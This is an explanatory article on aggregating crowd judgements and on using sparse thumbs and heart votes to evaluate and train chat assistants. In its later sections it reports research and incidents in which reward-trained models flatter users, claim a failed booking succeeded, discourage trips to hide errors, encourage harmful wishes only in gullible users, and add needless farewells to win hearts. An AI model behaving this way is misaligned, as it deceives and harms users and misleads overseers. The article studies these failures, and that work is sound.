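| Method | Claims judged correctly | What a voter has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen participant | 62% | One judgement |
| Majority vote | about 70% | A yes or no |
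| Average of the probabilities | 73–75% | A probability |
| Average of the log odds | 77% | A probability |
| Ratings adjusted to each person's record | 82% | A probability, and ratings of claims with known answers |
| Adjustments estimated without an answer key | 83% | A probability, and a long record of ratings |

Asking voters for a probability instead of a yes or no raised accuracy by three to five points. The voter still makes one click, but also has to think about how sure she is. That extra effort may not always be worth asking for, because the paid workers in Gordon's study mostly used the two ends of their scale, which is close to voting yes or no.

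Averaging log odds instead of probabilities added another two to four points using the same ratings. The designer needs to cap extreme ratings, because a rating of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds. Without a cap, one careless click at the end of the scale would outweigh everyone else's ratings.

The biggest gain came from learning how to interpret each person's confidence. Participants who report 0.9 may be right 90% of the time or only 60%, and a system can correct for this if it knows how often each person has been right at each level of confidence. Learning this from claims with known answers raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. But rating 50 such claims at 20 seconds each takes a voter 17 minutes, and the system could already answer them. The version without an answer key spares voters those questions and did just as well, since a difference of one point on 1,200 claims is within the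 margin of error. It used the same alternation as Dawid and Skene's method, so it also relies on the crowd being right more often than not.

Both Microsoft models show that learning about individual voters doesn't require probabilities, so the graded scale can't account for the whole gain from 70% to 83%. A voter's rating shows how sure they are about a claim, and their record shows how much to trust that confidence.

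A voter's record takes time to build, and the system has to recognize the same person each time. Stinson's participants rated 1,200 claims each, and the Microsoft workers cast an average of 99 votes. A visitor to a public website may mark five claims and never return. Even if the system had the right answers to all five, its reliability estimate for a visitor who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points after a hundred votes. The system has to use the crowd's average reliability for such visitors, and the weighted vote becomes a majority vote again.

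## What the few thumbs cast on a chat assistant reveal

On a chat assistant, even a majority vote is rarely possible, because usually only the person who asked sees the answer. Most answers get no votes. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that users marked about 4% of the messages from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. At such rates a popular assistant can still collect many thousands of votes, but the answers that get votes are a poor sample of all its answers if people vote more readily when they are annoyed.

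### Two counts and three unknowns

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, ask how a developer who has only the votes to go on can estimate the share of good answers. Three quantities matter:

- q is the share of all answers that are good;
- r is the rate at which users vote on good answers;
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is how many times likelier a vote is on a bad answer than on a good one.

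Suppose for now that voters make no mistakes, so that every thumbs-up goes to a good answer and every thumbs-down to a bad one. Then

thumbs-up per answer = q × r

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × κ × r

The developer can count the thumbs on the left but has three unknowns on the right. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, all of these fit the counts exactly:

| Share of good answers (q) | Users vote on this share of good answers (r) | Users vote on this share of bad answers | κ |
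|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 11.1% | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 16.7% | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| 0.33 | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.70 | 7.1% | 33.3% | 4.7 |
| 0.85 | 5.9% | 66.7% | 11.3 |

The counts show only that at least 5% of the answers are good and at least 10% are bad, so q, the share of good answers, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.90. More votes don't narrow this range, because they only make the 5% and the 10% more precise. The share of good answers among those nobody marked is just as uncertain. It is 76% if q is 0.70, and 29% if q is 0.30.

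Dividing one equation by the other removes r:

q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

So the odds that an answer is good equal the odds of a thumbs-up among the votes, multiplied by κ. The share of votes that are thumbs-up, one third in this example, equals the probability that an answer is good only if κ is 1.

Thumbs-up can outnumber thumbs-down even when unhappy users are likelier to vote, because there are more good answers to vote on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports that 75.7% of the votes in its October 2024 sample were thumbs-up. Assuming voters made no mistakes, 76% of answers were good if users were equally likely to vote on good and bad ones (κ = 1), 89% if they were 2.5 times as likely to vote on bad ones (κ = 2.5), and 61% if they were half as likely (κ = 0.5). The study advises against comparing its rates with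 those for general use, because voters are self-selected and their conversations may differ from ordinary ones.

It treats trends within the votes as informative, which is reasonable as long as κ is constant. In November, the share of thumbs-up fell to 73.4%. Claude's answers may have got slightly worse, but a 13% rise in κ would have produced the same drop with no change in the answers.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

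Part of the bias comes from differences between topics, and a developer can correct that part without guessing. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers about code, of which 60% are good, and 1,000 about cooking, of which 90% are good. Programmers vote on 10% of their answers and cooks on 2%, regardless of quality. Of the 120 votes, 78 are thumbs-up, or 65%, although 75% of all the answers are good. The developer can recover the true figure by weighting each topic's thumbs-up rate by its number of answers instead of its number of votes.

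Morandi and Viswanathan's program reweights votes by topic, and finds the topics automatically by grouping questions with similar content. For topics with few votes, it also uses the overall pattern, so three thumbs-down on a rare subject aren't enough to rate it poorly. But reweighting by topic can't correct for unhappy programmers voting more often than happy ones.

To do that, the program needs priors, which are ranges of values the developer considers likely before seeing the votes. The researchers centre r on 7%, with about a two-thirds chance that it lies between 4% and 11%. They centre κ on 2.5, with a similar chance that it lies between 1.4 and 4.6. They set no comparable expectation for q.

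In the example with 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, a κ between 1.4 and 4.6 implies that q is between 0.41 and 0.70. An r of at most 11% implies that q is at least 0.45. Together, the two priors narrow the plausible range for q from 0.05–0.90 to roughly 0.45–0.70.

Morandi and Viswanathan stress that these priors describe how people use the buttons, not how good the assistant is, and can therefore carry over from one version to the next. This defence is fair if somebody has measured r and κ for the product. Without those measurements, it is weaker than it sounds, because once the votes are counted, the formula turns any belief about κ into a belief about q.

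The researchers' method for a new product has the developer provisionally assume that about half the answers are good. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, this gives an r of 10% and a κ of 2, which become the centres of the priors. But putting those values back into the equations just returns the assumed q of 0.50, as would happen with any other pair of counts. For the Claude votes of October 2024, the method would set κ at 0.32 and again return a q of 0.50. The researchers reply that the priors are wide enough to absorb an error in the starting assumption. The program's estimate can move away from 0.50, but the vote counts provide little evidence about which direction it should move.

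The paper also cites a deployed product where the share of good answers was 34% judging by the votes and 83% after correction. Such a gap would require a κ of about 9.5, far above the range the researchers consider typical. Both percentages come from Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025), a technical disclosure that, according to the later paper, included no public, reproducible test.

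### How the method did on simulated votes

To test the method on answers of known quality, Morandi and Viswanathan took 5,000 questions from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which each question has four answers from language models, each scored from 1 to 10 by OpenAI's GPT-4. They counted a score of 7 or more as good, which 62.5% of the 20,000 answers received. Their program sorted about half of the answers into 18 topics and discarded the rest because the questions didn't fit any topic.

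A simulator then cast the votes, drawing r at random between 2% and 12% and κ between 1 and 10 for each topic. The simulated voters always judged answers correctly. They voted on 16.7% of answers, several times the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers give as typical of real products.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share of thumbs-up | 26% | none given |
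| Reweighting by topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| The same r and κ for every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Separate r and κ per topic, vague priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Separate r and κ per topic, informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

Only the last method's interval includes the true 62.5%. Reweighting by topic gives a narrow interval that misses this value, because it assumes that κ is 1 within each topic. More data would make that interval narrower without moving it towards the true value.

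Two rough calculations show how much the last method's success depends on its priors. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up to about 4.4% of all answers. Dividing that by the prior's 7% gives a q of 62%, which is almost exactly right because 7% is also the average of the rates from which the simulator drew. With the κ prior, multiplying the odds among the votes by 2.5 gives a q of only 47%, which is too low. The program's 55% is about halfway between the two.

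The paper treats centring r on 10% as equally reasonable. If the developer had done that, the rough figures would have been 44% and 47%, and the program's estimates would presumably have been close to those, more than 15 points too low. The researchers do advise developers to vary the priors and see how much the answer changes.

They also varied the bias. When the largest possible κ was 3, 10 and 30, the informed method missed by 4, 8 and 13 points, respectively, while the plain share of thumbs-up missed by 18, 36 and 43. But when κ was 1 everywhere, the informed method corrected for a bias that didn't exist, so it missed by 12.5 points, while the plain share missed by only 2.5.

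Finally, they repeated the main test with 50 fresh sets of simulated voters, and the informed method's interval included the truth every time. But the truth was 62.5% in all 50 runs and the intervals were typically 40 points wide, so always answering "between 30% and 70%" without looking at the votes would also have been right every time. Testing assistants that were 40% or 90% good would have shown whether the method can tell a good one from a bad one.

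### What a random audit adds

The simplest remedy is to grade a random sample of answers. Suppose a developer draws 100 from all the answers, whether or not anyone voted on them, and human graders find 70 good. Then q is 0.70, give or take 9 points, which rules out the 0.30 that fitted the vote counts equally well. This interval is less than half as wide as the one the informed priors typically produced, and it needs no guess about who votes. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking their own estimate against such a sample.

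The audit also lets the developer use votes to track later changes in q. With q at 0.70, κ in the example must be about 4.7. If thumbs-up then rise from 5% to 6% the next month and thumbs-down fall from 10% to 9%, the formula puts q at 0.76, provided κ hasn't changed. Votes on a million answers can detect this six-point improvement, which another audit of 100 answers couldn't do reliably. The developer would still need to repeat the audit occasionally, because a new button or a new kind of user could change κ.

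Xu and colleagues carried out something close to this on BlenderBot 3. They paid crowd workers to grade thousands of its messages as good or bad, three workers to a message, including messages on which nobody had voted. Users who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason, so the researchers graded each kind of complaint separately:

| What the user did | Share of messages that graders called good |
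|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No vote | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

The graders put the share of good bot messages at 83%, while the votes, split about evenly between up and down, would suggest half.

We can combine these percentages with the number of messages in each row to calculate how informative each vote was. Users voted on about 3.3% of good messages and 6.8% of bad ones, so κ was about 2.1. A thumbs-down was 4.8 times as likely on a bad message as on a good one, but a thumbs-up was only 1.9 times as likely on a good message as on a bad one. A message without a vote was barely more likely to be good than the average message.

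BlenderBot's users also violate the assumption that voters make no mistakes. Graders rated about 49% of the disliked messages as good. As a result, even with the correct κ of 2.1, q comes out at 66% instead of more than 80%. Testing a method only on simulated voters who are always right would not reveal this error.

The graders' ratings aren't definitive either. Graders judged whether a message made sense, stayed on topic and was inoffensive, while the user knew what he had wanted from it. Some of the disagreement between them therefore comes from different standards for a good message, not just from unreliable votes.

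### Predicting the vote from the conversation

Hong and colleagues tested whether votes can be predicted from the conversation, which wouldn't be possible if they were mostly accidents and bad moods. They used records from what they call a mainstream Chinese assistant. They don't name the product, but most of them work on Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao. The conversations date from January to March 2026 and come from users who had agreed to share them.

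The researchers gave 26 language models 1,000 answers that users had liked and 1,000 that they had disliked, each with the conversation that preceded it, and asked the models which were which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | All answers | Liked answers | Disliked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
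| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Judge trained on users' votes | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 26 models, but it still missed more than a third of the dislikes. All of them leaned towards approval. The researchers then trained their own judge on about 17,000 other votes from the same assistant, and it recognized many more of the dislikes. Its training data came from May 2026, after the test conversations, so it can't have memorized the answers.

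Three people with years of customer service experience also tried to predict users' votes, on 50 answers each, and were right 68%, 74% and 66% of the time. With so few answers, any of those scores could be off by more than ten points, so it isn't clear whether the best models do better than people.

The votes therefore follow a pattern that a judge can learn, but the test probably makes them look more orderly than they are, because language models had selected the cases for being clear, credible and representative. The selection also detected dissatisfaction from users' behaviour, such as asking the same question again, so some negative cases may not have started with a click on the dislike button.

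Users disliked answers more often for being too long or incomplete than for being wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the reasons for dissatisfaction, and people checked the resulting groups. Verbosity accounted for 34% of the disliked answers, incomplete work for 25%, factual errors for 11%, and doubts about the reliability of information for 10%. Lowering the confidence score of an answer's claims after every thumbs-down would therefore often penalise true claims because the answer was too long.

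Votes also depend on who casts them. Most changes to the instructions gave the models little or no consistent help. The exception was telling them to first work out what the user knew, wanted and felt, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models.

### Why more options did not help the judges

Hong and colleagues also let the models answer "neutral". This almost inevitably lowered accuracy, because every test answer had been either liked or disliked, so "neutral" was always wrong. The models used it mainly for difficult disliked answers. The Claude models labeled 38.5% of the disliked answers "neutral".

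Finer rating scales did no better than a plain yes or no. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 rate answers on scales from 1–4 up to 1–7, recognition of disliked answers ranged from 43% to 59%, compared with 56% to 65% for yes or no. Scoring an answer on several separate qualities was worst, at 20% to 42%. Users don't add up marks for accuracy, depth and tone before pressing dislike, and a model that scores answers this way still needs a cutoff for which totals count as a dislike.

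This doesn't contradict Stinson's finding that crowds do better when people give a probability instead of a yes or no. Stinson's study compared people's stated uncertainty with the truth, while UXBench compared models' stated uncertainty with a user's click. The experiment didn't test whether users of a chat assistant would reveal more on a five-point scale.

A judge that predicts votes could in principle estimate the missing votes by grading a random sample of the answers nobody voted on. But it has been trained only on answers that received votes. People may not have bothered to vote on answers that were slightly dull or slightly wrong, and we can't infer the judge's accuracy on those answers from its accuracy on the ones with votes.

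### Remarks in conversation, and a bare "wrong"

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make a stronger claim for feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, but they studied remarks that users type during a conversation, such as corrections or complaints, rather than thumbs. They wanted to know why earlier tests had found such remarks of little use for improving answers.

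The researchers took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's model o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four different ways, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out something essential, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. In one, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's remark.

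The researchers tested three kinds of remark, and the least informative, which merely states that something is wrong, is close to a thumbs-down:

| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Qwen3-8B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Also that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Also what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Also how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare "wrong" gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. For Gemini, that was a gain of only 3.4 points, barely more than chance could produce, since the researchers tried the shorter remarks on only 400 answers. Gemini found most of the faults without help. The smaller model gained ten points, too many to be due to chance.

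These figures make the thumbs-down look more useful than it is, because every answer in the experiment was faulty. On BlenderBot 3, graders judged about half the messages with a thumbs-down to be good, and a model that tries to fix a good answer may make it worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test what happens when a model is told that a good answer is wrong.

They also tried 1,000 remarks from real conversations, after removing those that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Gemini addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it was given the remark and 70% when it wasn't. For Qwen, the figures were 53% and 26%. This evidence is weaker, because a revision counted as a success if it addressed the remark, which favors the model that had read it. The language model that judged success also agreed only slightly better than chance with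 a human checker. Their kappa (unrelated to the κ above) was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 on the artificially damaged answers.

The claim in the title rests on a further comparison. The researchers picked out cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. On the damaged answers, it chose the revision that fixed the problem 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 81% when Qwen had. On the real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge could also declare a tie, so not every miss was a vote for the faulty revision, but it often preferred a revision that improved the style and kept the original mistake.

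The study shows that models have more trouble recognizing a repair when they couldn't have made it themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault alone, and 72% of the time where it had needed the remark to fix it. "Can not detect" is still too strong, because the judge was right in most of the artificial cases.

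This is a problem for any developer who saves money by using a language model instead of people to grade a random audit. The model will tend to pass errors that a similar model made and failed to detect, so the audit will overestimate q. A user's thumbs-down may be the only sign that one of those answers was wrong.

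## Thumbs as a training reward at OpenAI and Meta

Developers can also use votes to train an assistant, which learns to write more of whatever earned a thumbs-up, whether that was a correct answer or a compliment. OpenAI added a thumbs-based reward to a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Meta trained models on users' heart reactions, and in March 2026 another Meta team reported that predictions of users' thumbs votes were unsuitable for training a model directly.

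### From a thumb to a reward

During training, an assistant writes many thousands of new replies, and no user is there to vote on them. The developer therefore first trains a reward model, a separate program that predicts whether a user would approve of a reply. The usual steps are:

1. Collect replies that users voted on, with the conversation before each one, and label them 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval.
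2. Train the reward model to give each reply a probability p of approval. The penalty is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0.
3. Have the assistant write several replies to a new prompt, and let the reward model score them.
4. Adjust the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The last two steps are a form of reinforcement learning. Laboratories had mostly trained reward models on comparisons in which a paid annotator picked the better of two replies to the same prompt. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply in a conversation that nobody else had. A thumbs-up may mean that the user liked the reply, the topic or something earlier in the conversation, and the reward model has to distinguish between these.

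Han, Chen and colleagues tested how much it matters that a thumbs vote rates one reply without comparing it with another (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They took a public dataset of paired replies that annotators had compared, discarded one reply from each pair and used the annotators' preferences to label the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' preferences than one trained on pairs. But because the labels came from annotators who had compared two replies, the test didn't measure the quality of real users' votes.

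Developers normally also penalize the assistant for drifting from its earlier version. If a reply had probability π₀ before training and has reward r, the best trade-off between reward and drift gives it a new probability proportional to

π₀ × e^(r/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty for drifting. Suppose an assistant answers a question candidly 80% of the time and flatteringly 20% of the time, and the reward model predicts approval with probability 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.7 for the flattering one. If β is 0.1, the flattering answer gains a factor of e², or 7.4, over the candid one, and the assistant gives it 65% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 93% of the time. Half the users would have approved of the candid answer, yet it almost disappears.

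This is a simple case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that makes its replies less accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy grows when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies the model could already produce.

### Training directly on single labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does not use a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) designed it for data in which each reply has a single label, good or bad. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

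KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For each labelled reply it calculates

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the frozen copy)

so r is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the replies that the new model would write. With σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), the same S-shaped function as in CoBayes, the value of a reply is

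σ(β(r − z₀)) if its label is good

σ(β(z₀ − r)) if its label is bad

Training raises the average value. If a crude change makes a good reply more likely only by pushing the whole model away from its frozen copy, z₀ also rises and cancels the gain. The model does better by learning what distinguishes good replies. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts.

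Because σ is S-shaped, a label has the most influence when r equals z₀, and less as r moves away from z₀. If β is 0.1 and a reply marked good has an r that is 50 below z₀, which can happen with a long reply, the label has only about 3% of its maximum influence. KTO therefore gives little weight to votes that strongly contradict what the model has learned. Some of those votes are accidental, but others may be correct and hard to learn from.

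KTO can also handle very unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, so with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. In one test, they discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still did better than Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that needs pairs. In another, they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting model beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

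OpenAI's GPT-4 judged those contests, and the labels came from research collections rather than thumbs votes in a product. The tests therefore show that good single labels can be enough for training. When labels conflict, KTO in its standard form moves towards the majority. Unlike CoBayes, it doesn't estimate how reliable each voter is, so a user who knows the subject has no more influence than one who doesn't. KTO trains a model towards whatever the labels record. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make models more factual, but labels that record users' pleasure would train models to please.

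### A warning from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used KTO to study what happens when some users reward bad behaviour. The main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the votes and started another round.

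| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

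Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users, whose background text suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, reward harmful support. The model learned to recognize these users and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result did not depend on the text explicitly describing the users as gullible.

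Average scores can hide such behaviour. Even if every reply to the 2% of users who were susceptible were harmful, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points. The model trained with them scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

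The simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed, and the paper calls the setup for risky advice unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if susceptible users exist and the model can recognize them, but it can't show how many real users would reward such replies or whether a lab's other rewards would outweigh their votes.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, the world's most popular assistant became sycophantic after an update that included a reward for thumbs. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the sequence of events:

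- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to release the update, and by Friday all users had it.
- Over the weekend, staff watched how people used it. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation.
- On Monday 28 April, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

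By OpenAI's account, the model did more than pay compliments. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

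The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

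The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward, because OpenAI used thumbs as one of its measures. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the reward will make the model flatter more, and the thumbs in the trial will make that look like an improvement. Agreement between the reward and the trial was therefore not independent evidence, just as it wasn't when NELL's two readers both misread the word "cookies".

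#### What OpenAI said and what it showed

OpenAI says the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says thumbs can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and presents no data to support it. OpenAI doesn't say in either post how much weight the thumbs had, how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, or what the update would have been like without the thumbs.

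The combined explanation is plausible. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and three new changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.08. The candid reply still wins by 0.12 with any one change and by 0.04 with any two, but with all three it loses by 0.04. Each change would look harmless when tested alone, and removing any one of them would have prevented the problem. The question of how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs would then have no single answer.

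OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, was simpler and said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more detailed. The first post also says that OpenAI teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the reward added in April was probably not OpenAI's first use of them.

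OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It added in the second post that it would test for sycophancy before releases and let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers looked good. It did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs.

#### Whether approval is the source

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. One analysis found that a reply's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether annotators preferred it. But an earlier study had found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, not on preferences. A later attempt to reproduce that result with OpenAI's models failed.

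*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly in the earlier stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example replies. It objects that the usual explanation blames users' preferences for sycophancy that may result from developers' decisions, even though developers benefit when a flattering model keeps people engaged.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the earlier example, the assistant had already learned to give the flattering answer 20% of the time before any training on approval, and the reward raised this to 65%. OpenAI likewise says only that thumbs amplified the shift. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also considers standard preference training, in which annotators compare pairs of answers, so its argument does not settle what live users' thumbs add.

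### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta published measurements of a model trained with and without a reward for users' reactions. The reward was based on the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, not the thumb. The researchers had compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

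Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, of which 100,000 had hearts. They labelled all the others 0, although most of the users who saw those replies had probably not reacted at all. A missing heart is much weaker evidence of a fault than a thumbs-down is.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

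| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts, with a 95% interval of 187 to 374. The interval for the smaller gain is 7 to 187, so that gain may be close to zero. These intervals assume that each prompt is independent, but a few enthusiastic users can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

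The heart-trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions and began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest heart weight kept saying goodbye.

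The assistant learned to say goodbye because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so the reward model learned to associate hearts with farewells. It then rewarded the assistant for farewells, even though they did not make the conversation more pleasant.

The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, even though some people had given hearts to answers they thought correct. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to be useful only for tone and style. The model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely like. The separate rewards for helpfulness and safety only partly protected the qualities that hearts did not measure.

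These side effects are much milder than those in the 2024 simulation. But the safety figures are averages over a set of test prompts, and the paper does not report looking for harm concentrated among susceptible users. Neither the GPT-4o episode nor Meta's experiment shows whether a deployed model has learned to single out such users, but both confirm the broader concern that a model can earn approval through behavior its developers never wanted.

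### Four faults in predicting thumbs

Another team at Meta went further in testing which reactions could serve as rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to talk to the characters more often and for longer. The main reward came from annotators who compared replies. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether they would continue the conversation, give a heart, or press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

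They found four faults that make the thumbs predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

**Delayed feedback.** Users seldom press thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question, and instead wait to approve the final answer. The predictor therefore scores a long answer higher than a useful question, although the answer may have been good only because of the question. This bias may help explain why the heart-trained models asked fewer follow-up questions.

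Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they and the model are exchanging thanks and goodbyes. The predictor therefore learns to score such pleasantries highly wherever they appear. Nie and colleagues see this as the same kind of sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

**Unequal votes across tasks.** The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and making images. A predictor can use this as a shortcut, recognizing the task and ignoring the quality of the reply. Suppose two tasks get the same number of votes, with 90% thumbs-up on one and 50% on the other. A predictor that knows only the task will score a randomly chosen liked reply above a randomly chosen disliked one 74% of the time, if ties count as half, but it can't tell a good reply from a bad one within either task. The heart predictor scored 85% on this measure,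 and some of that may come from recognizing the kinds of conversations in which people give hearts.

The predictor gives too much weight to how happy the user sounded earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. The user's earlier mood helps predict votes, since a happy user is likely to approve of the next message too, but it gives the assistant little information about which of two possible replies is better.

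A model that predicts thumbs accurately can therefore still be a poor training reward. When it is tested on real conversations, it can score well by using any clue that helps predict the thumb, including clues unrelated to the quality of the reply.

### The failed version and what followed

The team's V12 shows what can happen when training optimizes too heavily for a reward model's scores. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had typically reached 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored V12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day trial with real users, a measure of how widely people engaged with the characters barely changed (+0.05%), and a measure of how deeply they engaged fell by 2.9%.

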